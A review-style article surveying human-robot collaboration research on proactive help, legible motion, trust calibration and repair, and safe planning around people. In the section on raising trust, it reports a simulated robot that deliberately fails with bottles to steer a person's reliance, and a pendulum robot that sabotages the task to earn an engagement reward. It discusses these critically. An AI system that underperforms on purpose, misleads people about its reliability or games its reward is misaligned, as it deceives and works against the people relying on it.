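| | Person waited | Robot waited | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 37.4 s | 0 s | 112.3 |
| PACE without progress | 3.9 s | 16.7 s | 28.3 |
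| PACE | 4.3 s | 5.9 s | 18.8 |

Nearly all of the time saved for the person came from the robot starting before they asked. Tracking the person's hand didn't reduce their waiting any further, but it cut the robot's waiting by almost two thirds, mostly before the last handover. That handover followed the longest action, where elapsed time alone is a poor predictor of when the person will finish. The difference in combined cost between the two versions of PACE was statistically significant, although two of the 12 participants had also provided training data. Five participants wrote that they preferred the robot to monitor their progress.

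These results don't show that PACE would have prevented the false starts that Xu and colleagues found. PACE decides when the robot should stop sorting and get ready, and the robot then waits for the person before starting the joint action. If the robot arrives early, it loses a few seconds. The vision-language-action model had already fetched the tool and failed at the next stage, when it had to keep still until the person reached out.

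PACE also needs a fixed order of steps, a reference recording for each action, and sensors on the person's hand. The vision-language-action model needs none of these, but it learns waiting and moving from the same examples and can confuse the two. A designer could combine the approaches by using an estimate of progress to decide when to fetch the tool and requiring a visible signal, such as an open hand, before the arm leaves its waiting position.

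## Who decides when the robot helps, and how it shows what it will do

A robot that waits to hand over a screwdriver until it sees an open hand leaves the final decision to the person. The person could also make the whole decision by asking for each tool, or the robot could make it alone. *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution* (Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues, 2016) compared three arrangements with 18 people, who each set out objects on a tray with a two-armed robot across the table.

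In one version, the robot moved an object only when the person said "Robot, can you help me?" In another, it stepped in when the person took longer than expected to complete the next step. Baraglia and colleagues call this version reactive, although the robot acts unprompted. The third, proactive version moved an object whenever it could without getting in the person's way. The robot always knew the finished layout, so it only had to decide when to act and which object to move.

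Everyone set out a tray of four objects and a tray of six with each version. One object was always where only the robot could reach it, so the robot had to act at least once for each tray.

| | On request | When the person seemed stuck | Whenever possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's actions, four objects | about half | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Robot's actions, six objects | about half | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| People who ranked it first | 4 | 1 | 13 |
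| People who ranked it last | 3 | 14 | 1 |

People took longest when they had to ask for help, and on both trays they took significantly longer than with the proactive robot. They finished about as fast with the robot that waited for signs of trouble as with the proactive one, even though the waiting robot did only about half as much. The robot's arms were so much slower than a person's that moving more objects saved hardly any time.

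The version most people wanted was therefore also one of the two fastest, but speed can't explain the ranking. The robot that waited for trouble was nearly as quick, and 14 of the 18 people ranked it last. Some called it "lazy" or "hesitant", and one participant worked more slowly to give it time to help. Ratings of the interaction were more closely related to how much the robot did than to how long the tray took. People seem to have wanted a partner that did its part. When they controlled the robot, they gave it about half the objects, and the proactive robot also took about half.

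When the researchers asked directly, 12 people preferred the robot to take the initiative and six preferred to keep control. But the experiment suited a proactive robot. The robot worked from a known goal, so it was unlikely to bring something useless, and participants had to log every step on a tablet, which gave them something to do while the arm moved.

### What it costs to ask

People also take time before they ask for help. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (San Martin, Hagenow and colleagues, 2025), 20 people built a 32-piece puzzle with a robot arm that fetched pieces on command. The researchers had hidden the 23rd piece in a cardboard box. Anyone who was stuck could say "need help" and talk to a human assistant outside the room.

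Participants took 2.1 minutes on average to ask for help after realising they needed it, in a task that lasted about 26 minutes. Two never asked. Many said they didn't want to bother the assistant, and some worried about looking incapable.

In interviews, several of the 20 participants expected to ask a robot for help sooner than a person, because it wouldn't judge them. Eleven also liked the idea of a robot that helped without being asked, whereas only six preferred unprompted help from a human. But nobody in the study had received help from such a robot, so these answers are guesses. Seven wanted hints instead of complete help, and five of them would have liked the robot to point at the missing piece without moving it.

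A robot that helps without being asked may still not save time. In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (Arreghini, Iani and colleagues, 2026), 18 people built a seven-layer tower from memory. Each layer had four coloured bricks, one of which was out of reach. People were fastest when they worked alone and fetched that brick themselves. They were slower with a small wheeled robot that brought the brick on request, and no faster with one that brought it as soon as they started a layer. Still, 12 people liked the proactive robot best, five preferred the one they had to ask, and one preferred to work alone. Those who preferred to ask wanted more control.

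An operator secretly controlled the robot, so participants probably saw proactive help at its best. Only the proactive version announced mistakes, and some people may have preferred it for that reason. Arreghini and colleagues contrast their result with a later version of the tray study, citing it as evidence that most people wanted to control the timing. The 2016 figures don't support that contrast, because the same share of people, two thirds, preferred the robot to take the initiative.

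### When initiative gets in the way

Both of those robots had access to the plan for the tray or tower. In *When May I Help You?*, Vitry, Maeder and colleagues (2026) put 28 pairs of people in an escape room with a robot that had no list of the puzzles or their answers. The robot, a child-sized humanoid, used a language model to talk and could look up facts about objects in the room.

One version passed on scheduled hints but otherwise replied only when somebody used its name. The other replied to everything anyone said, and if nobody interacted with it for 90 seconds, it asked how the pair were getting on. Thirteen of 14 pairs succeeded with the quiet robot and 10 of 14 with the talkative one. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077), and the average ratings didn't differ significantly either.

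People who were used to robots rated the quiet version more intelligent, while newcomers rated the talkative one more competent and felt less discomfort with it. People used to language models solved the second puzzle in 581 seconds on average with the quiet robot and 906 with the talkative one. Vitry and colleagues suspect that these people had learned to phrase their questions well, and that the talkative robot interfered by also responding to what they said to each other. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because the study made many comparisons between small groups. But it suggests that a robot should be slower to offer help when it doesn't know what would be useful.

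### Predictable and legible movement

When the robot decides for itself, the person has to predict what it will do. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) pointed out in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* that this involves two opposite inferences. An observer who knows the robot's goal can infer how it will move, and the motion is predictable if it matches that expectation. An observer who doesn't know the goal has to infer it from the movement, and the motion is legible if they can do so quickly and confidently.

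Suppose two cups stand close together and a robot reaches for the one on the right. A straight path is predictable because people expect it, but it starts out almost the same as the path to the left-hand cup. If the robot's hand swings out to the right first, an observer can tell sooner which cup it is reaching for, though someone who already knew would find the swing odd.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turned this into a calculation. The robot assumes that the person judges its goal by the detour its hand makes, much as the gift-wrapping robot judged people's goals:

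P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × e^−(C + V_G(now) − V_G(start))

P(G) is the probability of goal G before the robot moves, and C is the cost of its path so far. V_G is the lowest possible cost of reaching G from a given position. The expression in brackets is therefore the extra cost of going to G by this route. The cost can be the distance, but Dragan and Srinivasa mostly used squared speed added up over the movement.

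In an invented example, the cups are 60 cm in front of the robot's hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right. Each 5 cm of detour makes a cup less likely by a factor of e. The table compares three routes to the right-hand cup, each made of two straight segments that meet where the hand has moved 30 cm forward.

| Sideways position at 30 cm forward | Total distance | Probability of the right-hand cup at that point |
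|---|---|---|
| 5 cm right (the direct path) | 61 cm | 65% |
| 15 cm right | 64 cm | 85% |
| 60 cm right | 125 cm | 97% |

An extra 3 cm of travel makes the robot's goal much clearer. To find such paths, the planner starts from the predictable path and adjusts it to increase

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

where G* is the robot's real goal and f(t) gives more weight to the early part of the movement. The score is a weighted average of the probability that the observer gives to the right goal.

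By this formula, the widest swing in the table would be the clearest of the three at that point. But the formula divides all the probability between the two cups, while a real observer might think that the robot was broken or reaching for something else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited the path's cost. In an online test with 297 usable responses, people watched a dot move towards one of two goals. Exaggerating its path helped them identify the goal, but beyond a certain point, exaggerating it further did not help any more. In a follow-up, people who saw the first half of the most exaggerated path were less confident than those who saw a moderate one, and more likely to think that the dot was heading for neither goal.

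It's also hard to know what people expect, and a path that one person predicts may surprise another. In another experiment, with 432 people, the direct path matched expectations better for a dot and for a human arm, but not for a two-armed robot called HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for a bottle, each described a different path. One thought it would grasp the bottle from above, and another thought it would push against the neighbouring object.

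### Making tea with a robot

People in these experiments only watched videos. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) tested the same ideas in a shared task. A robot fetched a coloured cup for each tea order, and a person gathered ingredients from bins of the same colour. The sooner the person could tell which cup the robot was reaching for, the sooner they could start gathering.

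Eighteen people filled four orders with the robot using each of three kinds of motion: predictable, legible, and "functional." Functional motion is any path that reaches the cup without hitting something. The researchers chose functional paths that made the goal hard to guess, so the results for this motion are closer to a worst case than to a typical planner's performance. All the movements took the same time.

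The main test was the third order, where the two possible cups stood close together. People identified the cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster with legible motion. They were much slower with functional motion than with either of the others. On the first order, where the cups were further apart, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion because the direct path was already clear enough.

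Some people who had guessed early looked back at the robot to check, which used up much of the time saved, so total time did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion. They might have stopped checking after more than a few orders, but the study was too short to show this. Twelve of the 18 participants preferred legible motion overall. It also tended to get higher ratings for fluency and the other qualities, but these differences were not significant.

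People also rated the legible motion at least as predictable as the direct one, and some described the direct path as inefficient. In a follow-up without a shared task, 16 people imagined how the robot would move, then watched both versions. They picked the direct motion as the better match about 70% of the time. When a movement makes someone's job easier, they may come to feel that they had expected it. A questionnaire after a shared task is therefore a poor way to find out whether a person could have predicted the robot's movement.

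The functional motion came from a planner that had no model of the observer, but several people still looked for a motive behind it. One said the robot had "tricked" them, and another thought it was searching before it chose a cup.

### Moving to change the person's mind

The tea robot's movement showed the person which cup it had already chosen. In *Visual Proactivity*, Bo, Bejarano and colleagues (2026) used a robot's movement to influence the person's choice. In their experiment, a person carried an object towards one of four marked places, and a wheeled humanoid came to receive it. The robot showed which place it preferred by driving partly towards it, without using a screen or speech. This robot tries to change the person's goal, whereas the planner that looked for critical decision points steered people so that it could learn their goal.

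The robot predicts the person's path over the next 2.5 seconds and estimates which place they are heading for. It also finds the place closest to itself. It then drives towards a point between the two:

target = γ × place closest to the robot + (1 − γ) × person's predicted place

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, depends on how the directions of the person's and robot's routes compare. If the two places are 2 metres apart and γ is 0.75, the robot aims 1.5 metres away from where it expects the person to go. If the person keeps walking towards another place, the robot can either give way or slow down and ask them to choose.

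Thirty people each made four trips with this robot, four with one that drove towards their current position, and four with one that drove towards their predicted position. The researchers showed them where to go on each trip but did not explain how the robot would behave. In 54% of the cases that Bo and colleagues analysed with the proactive robot, people who had set off towards an outer place switched to an inner one, closer to the robot, without the robot saying anything. In 30% the robot changed course to meet the person, and in 16% it stopped signalling and asked.

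People rated the proactive robot higher than the one that followed their current position for fluency, for doing the right thing at the right time, and for proposing good solutions. They also found it more humanlike. But most questions meant to test whether people preferred it showed no significant difference, and its trips took 8.3 seconds longer on average. Bo and colleagues conclude that visual proactivity made the task more efficient, which is hard to reconcile with the longer trips.

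The switches may mean that the display made coordination easier. Two people walking towards each other often settle where to meet without speaking, but one of them has to head for a spot first. Here the robot did so, most people followed, and those who kept to their original course still got their handover. One participant first thought the robot was going to the wrong place, then realised that "it was guiding me by its movements".

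The same switches can also mean that people gave way to suit the robot. The robot's "optimal" place was the one closest to itself, regardless of how far the person had to carry the object or why they might want it elsewhere. Participants had little reason to insist on their destinations, since the researchers had assigned them and nothing depended on where the object ended up. Following a slow robot may also have seemed quicker than waiting for it to adapt to them.

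The study can't distinguish between these explanations, because people would switch under either one. A better test would give people a reason to prefer the outer place, such as a heavy object that belongs there, and count how often they switched anyway. Switching would then mean that the display was overriding their preferences. Bo and colleagues plan to study whether people feel less responsible for a decision when the robot has guided it.

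The robot might also make its display clearer by driving straight towards its preferred place. A target between two places indicates neither, so it could be less legible by Dragan's definition. But a robot that committed fully to its own choice would look less like it was making a suggestion.

### A robot that keeps changing

All these signals work better once a person has some experience with the robot. *A survey of robot learning from demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes an experiment in which 50 people answered questions about how a robot would move, before and after watching examples. They predicted its motion better after watching, but unnatural motion remained harder to predict. Dragan and Srinivasa also report that familiarisation has severe limits when the motion is unnatural.

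What people learn this way is useful only while the robot keeps behaving the same way. Suppose a robot has brought a wheel after the axle for ten carts, and the worker now holds out a hand for it without looking up. On the tenth cart the worker happened to mount the body first, so the robot updates its estimate and waits on the eleventh. The worker's model of the robot is now out of date, though the robot may have a better model of the worker. If the worker changes their assembly order in response, as some people did in the cart factory, the robot learns from that too, and each is trying to learn about a partner that keeps changing.

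There is little direct evidence for this problem. *Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) compared a robot that constantly adapted with a steadier one. The researchers expected participants to find the adaptive robot more competent, but they didn't, and the researchers think its quick adaptation made it too unpredictable. Participants preferred the steadier robot, but it also went near the open edge of the table less often, which made it easier to keep from falling off. The study is an imperfect comparison for robots that learn preferences, because its adaptive robot was exploring what its sensors could detect instead.

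Two participants in *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (2024) disagreed about which robot was more predictable. One found the non-adaptive robot more predictable because its speed and path never changed, and the other found the adaptive robot more predictable. Fifteen participants preferred working with the adaptive robot, although three of them said they would probably choose the non-adaptive one if they had to meet a high performance target.

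The evidence for adaptation is clearer in other studies. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), people preferred a robot that inferred their goal from their movement and changed its plan to fit, and rated it more fluent than less adaptive versions. In *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Lasota and Shah also found that people responded well to a robot that adapted its motion to theirs.

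These results may be more consistent than they seem. A robot that always goes to the object the person isn't reaching for changes its movements all the time, but it follows one rule that a person can learn. A robot that revises its preference weights after every surprise changes the rule itself, which should be much harder to follow. Showing this would take an experiment in which people predict the robot's next action at intervals while it learns, and researchers check whether the predictions get better or worse.

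The robot could also account for the person's learning. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes robots that estimate how willing a person is to adopt a new strategy. If the person is adaptable, the robot can keep to a better plan until they adopt it. If the person is stubborn, the robot follows their plan instead. Teams performed better this way than when only the robot adapted. However, this method also relies on the robot to judge which plan is better, so it raises the same question as the robot that drove towards its own preferred meeting place.

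The researchers who built the constantly adapting robot suggest changing its rules less often, which is a simpler remedy. The KAIST desk robot, which revises its written memory only once a day, could tell the person each morning what it will do differently.

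## Trust after a wrong prediction

A worker who holds out a hand for a wheel without looking up is relying on the robot to bring the right part. If the robot brings a wrench, the worker may look up next time or stop using the robot. In this field, trust usually means the willingness to rely on a robot. *Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020) adds that trust sums up a person's experience with the robot and that nobody can observe it directly. Researchers either infer it from behaviour, such as how often people step in, or ask people to rate it.

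Trust is calibrated when people rely on a robot as much as its reliability justifies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that glancing at a part takes 2 seconds and fitting a wrong part wastes 30. If the robot brings the wrong part one time in five, a worker who never looks loses 6 seconds per part on average, so looking saves time and failing to look is overtrust. If the robot is wrong one time in fifty, a worker who never looks loses only 0.6 seconds per part, so checking every part wastes time and is undertrust. Some loss of trust after a mistake can therefore be useful.

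### Following a robot that has just failed

Researchers at Georgia Tech tested overtrust in 2016 with a mock fire. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which a hidden researcher controlled, led volunteers to a conference room. With some volunteers it first went into the wrong room and circled twice, while with others it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had used to enter.

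Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* reports that all the volunteers followed the robot in an emergency, however badly it had performed before, unless it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. The experiment had 42 volunteers across all its versions.

The researchers think the robot became an authority figure because people were under time pressure. A worker at a bench has more time to look, so the result may not apply there. Overtrust has other causes too. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a home healthcare robot contradicted what people remembered. Many participants were still likely to follow its recommendations when they suspected a malfunction, regardless of how transparently it communicated. *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration*, a review,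 describes how overtrust can develop more slowly. People who work with a very reliable robot may stop monitoring it, and then keep using it after it shows signs of trouble.

### Betting on a robot or a coin

Most experiments on trust and failure give a robot a known task, then make it drop something, freeze or choose the wrong object. Choosing the wrong object most resembles mispredicting someone's intention, because in both cases the robot competently carries out the wrong plan.

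Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, compared all three kinds of failure in a preregistered study, fixing their hypotheses and main tests in advance. They showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a disposable water bottle in the trash. In the slip, the arm pushed the bottle instead of picking it up. In the freeze, it reached the bottle, stopped for 15 seconds and went back. In the three wrong choices, it threw away a reusable thermos, threw away a stapler, or put a marker pen in a mug.

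Before each video, participants bet $2 of their $10 payment on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. This rating becomes a score that is positive for a bet on the robot and negative for a bet on the coin. Someone who bets on the robot with confidence 4, then on the coin with confidence 3, goes from +4 to −3, a fall of 7. Violette and colleagues call this score perceived reliability and consider it related to trust but not identical to it. Its advantage over a questionnaire is that participants can lose money on a wrong bet.

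Each person first saw one of 11 videos. Five showed the five failures, one per video, five showed the same failures followed immediately by a success, and one showed only a success. The table shows the average change in score after that first video.

| What the robot did | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Freeze | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Marker in the mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
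| Stapler in the trash | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Thermos in the trash | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Success with no failure | – | +1.31 |

On average, slips reduced trust in the robot most, followed by freezes. But the evidence that the kind of failure matters is weaker than the averages suggest. With about 30 people per video, the averages are imprecise, and the difference between the failures just missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for multiple tests (q = 0.068).

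Another explanation for the thermos result is that 42% of participants thought the robot had succeeded. The researchers added the stapler and the marker to get clearer mistakes. Even then, some people seem to have given the robot partial credit. One participant who saw it throw away the stapler believed in its abilities but wasn't sure it would pick the right item next time.

Throwing away someone's thermos is worse for the owner than failing to pick up a bottle, yet it did not lower the bets. A robot that predicts intentions may likewise look more reliable than it is if it smoothly hands over the wrong part.

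Later successes restored most of the lost reliance. When the robot succeeded right after failing, the change in score did not differ significantly from the change after a success alone. After everyone had watched two more successful attempts, 95% of participants chose the robot with a confidence of at least 3, although this last choice involved no money. Participants whose first video had shown only a failure still scored lower than the rest, at 3.88 compared with 4.58. They had seen two successes in three attempts, which is little evidence for that much confidence, so part of the recovery may be overtrust.

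The participants could only watch, but Violette and colleagues point out that a person who sees a robot arm reach for a stapler may stop it before it can succeed.

### A robot that notices its mistakes

In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve six Tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot. The goal in each puzzle is to fill an outline, such as a rabbit, with seven flat pieces. The robot placed four pieces and the person placed three. In the second, fourth and sixth puzzles, the robot failed in one of three ways:

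- freezing: it stopped for 15 seconds while holding a piece, then placed it correctly
- planning: it put a small triangle where the parallelogram belonged
- grasping: it didn't close its gripper fully, then carried on as if it held the piece

Eighteen people experienced the same failure all three times, and the other 36 experienced each kind once. The researchers also scripted three reactions for the robot, and everyone experienced all of them. In one, the robot carried on as if nothing had happened. In another, it said that something could have gone wrong, apologised, and asked the person to fix anything that needed fixing. In the third, it named the error, apologised, and corrected it if there was anything to correct.

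Trust averaged 6.66 out of 7 after the first puzzle, which had no failures, and 5.69 after the first failure. People trusted the robot significantly more when it acknowledged a grasping or planning failure than when it carried on without doing so. It made no significant difference whether the robot named and corrected the error or only suspected one and asked for help. Some people liked being asked, while others felt that the robot was passing its work on to them. The robot apologised both when it corrected the error and when it asked for help, so the study can't separate the effect of noticing a mistake from that of apologising for it.

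Having the robot acknowledge that it had frozen did not significantly affect trust. The robot spoke only after it had placed the piece, when there was nothing left to fix. One participant had thought the pause was "processing time".

Repeating one failure instead of mixing different ones made no significant difference to trust either. After the second failure, people rated the robot less intelligent if the two failures were of different kinds, but this difference disappeared by the third. Only six people experienced each repeated failure, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect.

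The planning failure is the closest of the three to a wrong prediction. One participant wrote that the misplaced triangle "made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong". Similarly, a worker who expects the cart's body and receives a wheel may wonder whether they have forgotten a step, especially if they have come to use the robot as a reminder of what comes next.

People who had seen all three failures ranked planning and grasping failures as more severe than freezing, but in the betting study, freezing seemed to reduce trust in the robot more than a wrong choice did. However, the frozen arm in the video never moved the bottle, while the one in the puzzle finished its job. The viewers also didn't have to retrieve the thermos, whereas the puzzle solvers had a triangle in their way. A failure's consequences for the person may matter more than its technical type. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024),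 which studied robots that bathed and fed people, also found that the effect of errors on trust depended on the task and the group of participants.

A wrong prediction is harder for a robot to notice than the failures in the puzzles. Sensors can show that a gripper is empty, and a camera can show that a triangle is in the wrong place if the robot knows the solution. But a wheel is the wrong part only if the worker wants a different one, so the robot has to learn of its error from the worker's reaction. *Repairing Human Trust by Promptly Correcting Robot Mistakes* (2021) presents a system that listens for spoken concerns, works out what they refer to, and corrects the robot before the task fails. It handles mistakes such as a wrong action or a wrong location.

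### What an apology does not repair

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) tested a more expressive apology in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot that had an arm and a small screen. In one task it fetched foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it reported how many bricks were left in storage. In each task the robot first succeeded and showed a happy face. Later it failed, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

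In the delivery task, trust on a scale from 0 to 100 rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after the success and fell to 57.0 after the failure. After the apology it rose to 65.6, regaining 44% of the loss. In the counting task, 38% of the lost trust returned.

The apology helped ratings of the robot's manner more than ratings of its work. In the delivery task, ratings of qualities such as friendliness and communication returned to the high 70s. Ratings of competence and consistency had fallen from the 70s to the low 50s, and recovered only to the low 60s. After one failure, 90% of participants would have given the robot another similar task, but only 63% would after a second failure, even though the robot had apologised both times.

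Every group received an apology, so some of the trust might have returned without one. In *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping* (Chang, Torres and Stuart, 2025), trust recovered when the robot simply became reliable again. Nine people wore a gripper that appeared to obey spoken commands. During a faulty period, which lasted for about a third of its 81 grasps, the gripper often stopped before it had closed properly. The wearers could finish the grasp by moving their own wrist, and they did so without dropping anything. Their trust fell during the faulty period and rebounded afterwards.

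Promises are riskier than apologies. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that hadn't reacted to its failure. A robot that learns preferences should be particularly careful about making promises, because one correction may move its estimate only part of the way, as in the cart example, so it can easily make a similar mistake again.

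### Choosing actions for their effect on trust

A robot can also take trust into account before anything goes wrong. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner for a robot that clears a table with a person. The table holds three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. When the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or take the object themselves.

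| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The planner is a POMDP in which the hidden part of the state is the person's trust, a number from 1 to 7. It relies on two models that the researchers fitted to data from 222 people online. The first describes how trust changes:

new trust = α × old trust + β + random variation

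Each outcome, such as a success with a bottle or a failure with the glass, has its own α and β. In the data, trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it fell further after a failure if it had been high.

The second model gives the probability that the person lets the robot continue:

P(continue) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−V), where V = b × (points for success) + (1 − b) × (points for failure)

Here b is the person's belief that the robot will succeed with that object, which rises with trust. Suppose b is 70% for the glass. Then V is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 9 = −0.6, and the person lets the robot continue 35% of the time. If b rises to 90%, V is 1.8 and the person lets it continue 86% of the time. For a bottle, the same rise in b raises the probability only from 67% to 71%. The robot therefore has a reason to move the bottles first and leave the glass until the person trusts it more.

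Chen and colleagues compared this planner with one that ignored trust and went for the glass first, because it was worth the most points. They tested both with 201 people who watched videos and 20 who worked with a real robot. Teams scored significantly more points with the trust-aware planner in both experiments. With the real robot, people stepped in 71% less often for the glass and never for the can. The robot always succeeded, so people never needed to step in.

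Average trust did not differ significantly between the two planners. An early success with a risky object raised trust a lot, which made up for the interventions. The trust-aware robot did better because it chose a better time to attempt the glass. A robot that always started with the safest object might have done as well, but the study didn't include one.

### Raising trust and deserving it

The trust-aware robot made people more willing to let it carry a wine glass by first carrying three plastic bottles, which shows very little about whether it can handle the glass. This did no harm with a robot that never failed, but a robot that often broke glasses could use the same tactic. A home robot might similarly fetch a few obvious items correctly, then act on a doubtful guess once the person has stopped checking.

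Chen and colleagues' planner has some protection against this because it aims for a high team score rather than high trust. In a simulation, the robot had a 90% chance of dropping the glass and could fail on purpose. It first reached for the can. If the simulated person let it continue, the robot inferred that trust was high and deliberately failed with the bottles, so that the person would step in when it reached for the glass. Its average score was −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a planner that tried to maximise trust.

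This plan leads the person to the right decision about the glass by misleading them about the bottles. The researchers explain that their robot arm could not speak. A robot that can speak could warn the person that it often drops glasses. The plan also works only if the robot has an accurate estimate of its own failure rate and its reward matches what the person wants. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019), a person and a robot worked together to keep a pendulum upright, but the robot also earned a reward for getting the person involved. The robot unbalanced the pendulum on purpose, and people became more involved, but the pendulum spent less time upright.

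Lee, Fong and colleagues give their robot a different incentive: it earns a reward when the person's beliefs about its abilities are accurate. For each action, the reward is

Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ)

where the pᵢ are the true probabilities of success and failure, and the qᵢ are the probabilities the robot thinks the person has in mind. Suppose the robot succeeds 80% of the time. If the person expects 50%, the reward is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. If they expect 95%, it is 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85, and if they expect 80%, it reaches its maximum of 1. Too much confidence in the robot lowers the reward just as too little does.

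### When the robot has to infer the goal

Lee, Fong and colleagues' robot also had to infer what the person wanted. In the other tests of trust, no robot made a wrong prediction about a person's intention. The guide robot failed at finding a room, and the wearable gripper failed at closing on a block. The arm in the betting study had one fixed task, the puzzle robot had the solution in its program, and the construction robot responded to requests. Chen and colleagues' robot already had the goal of clearing every object from the table.

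In the experiment, a person and a robot collected items from a shopping list that only the person had seen. The person couldn't tell the robot what was on it. The robot couldn't pick up small sweets, and the person couldn't pick up a cleaning product. Either could signal this, for example by hovering over the item.

A robot that ignores such limits can misread the person's goal. In an invented example, the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the cleaning product is on the list. It also assumes that someone who needs the product has a 50% chance of leaving it alone on each turn. If the person doesn't touch it for three turns, the robot's estimate falls to 0.125 ÷ 1.125, or 11%. A robot that knows the person can't pick up the product would learn nothing from those turns and keep its estimate at 50%.

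The researchers recruited 28 people and analysed the results of 24, who each played five rounds. Half worked with a robot that modelled both partners' abilities, and half with one that only inferred the list. Teams with the first robot scored significantly higher over the last three rounds. At the end, its partners also trusted it more (p = 0.037), but they did not rate it significantly better at inferring their intentions.

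The experiment compares a robot that infers goals well with one that infers them less well over several rounds, but it doesn't isolate what happens to trust just after a wrong guess. The airplane study, in which participants confirmed every delivery, doesn't isolate this either.

People may not expect a robot to predict their intentions well. In a survey for *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025), ten people who had not yet worked with the robot generally trusted it with simple tasks but had significantly lower expectations of its ability to recognise their intentions. A wrong guess might therefore reduce people's trust less than a dropped part would. It might also confirm their doubts and make them less willing to let the robot guess again.

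## Physical safety when the prediction fails

Bringing a worker the wrong part wastes time, but a robot that misjudges where the worker's hand will be can hit it. A robot that moves close to people therefore needs a way to detect when its predictions have stopped working, and protection that still works when it fails to detect this.

### Lowering confidence after a surprise

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, had a robot estimate how far it could trust its own model of a person. Their example is a quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, crossing a room where somebody is walking. The robot assumes that the person wants to reach a certain place by a short route, and it predicts each step with a version of the "noisily optimal" formula:

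P(action) = e^(β × value of the action) ÷ (the sum of e^(β × value) over all possible actions)

Steps that lead to a longer route have a lower value. The number β sets how strongly the robot's prediction favors the best action. When β is 0, the robot predicts that all actions are equally likely.

Suppose a person chooses between two steps whose values differ by 2. The probability that they take the better step is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2β)), which is 0.98 when β is 2 and 0.55 when β is 0.1. If they face the same choice three times, the probability of taking the better step every time is 0.95 with the high β and 0.17 with the low one. A low β therefore spreads the prediction over much more of the floor, so the robot usually has to leave the person more room.

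Researchers often interpret β as how rational the person is, but Fisac and colleagues interpret it as how well the robot's model currently explains the person's behavior. Someone who walks around a puddle is behaving sensibly, but a robot that can't see the puddle will predict their path badly.

The robot keeps a belief over about ten values of β and updates it with Bayes' rule after each movement. To see the effect, take only the two values above and give each a probability of 50%. If the person takes the better step, the probability of the high β rises to 64%. If they take the worse one, it falls to 4%, and the person would have to take the better step six times in a row to bring it back above 50%. (The real system also lets old observations fade, which this example ignores.)

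The planner rejects any point on the quadcopter's path where the probability of a collision is above 1%. It adds a margin for the largest error the quadcopter could make in following its path. To save computing time, the planner treats the risk at the most dangerous moment as the risk of the entire path. A path with ten moments at 0.9% each would therefore pass, although its total risk could be as high as 9%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is optimistic, and they rely on the quadcopter replanning as it observes more of the person's movement.

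### A coffee spill and an unknown destination

The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. They compared the adaptive robot with one with β fixed at 10, which always relied on its model, and one with β fixed at 0.05, which hardly relied on its model.

| What the person did | Closest distance to the person | Robot's travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Walked straight to a known destination | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
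| Walked around a coffee spill unknown to the robot | Adaptive robot stayed furthest away | Adaptive robot was fastest |
| Visited two known destinations, then an unknown one | Similar for all three | Adaptive robot was several seconds faster |

Fisac and colleagues conclude that adapting β made the robot safer around both unknown obstacles and unknown goals. Their results support this for the unknown obstacle, a spill, but with the unknown goal, adapting β only made the robot faster.

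The robot with the low β came closer to people at the spill than the adaptive one did, which is also odd. One possible reason is the fixed 1% threshold. If a prediction spreads a person's position evenly over 200 patches of floor, each patch has a probability of 0.5%, so the planner would accept a path through any of them. A very vague prediction can therefore make a robot less careful.

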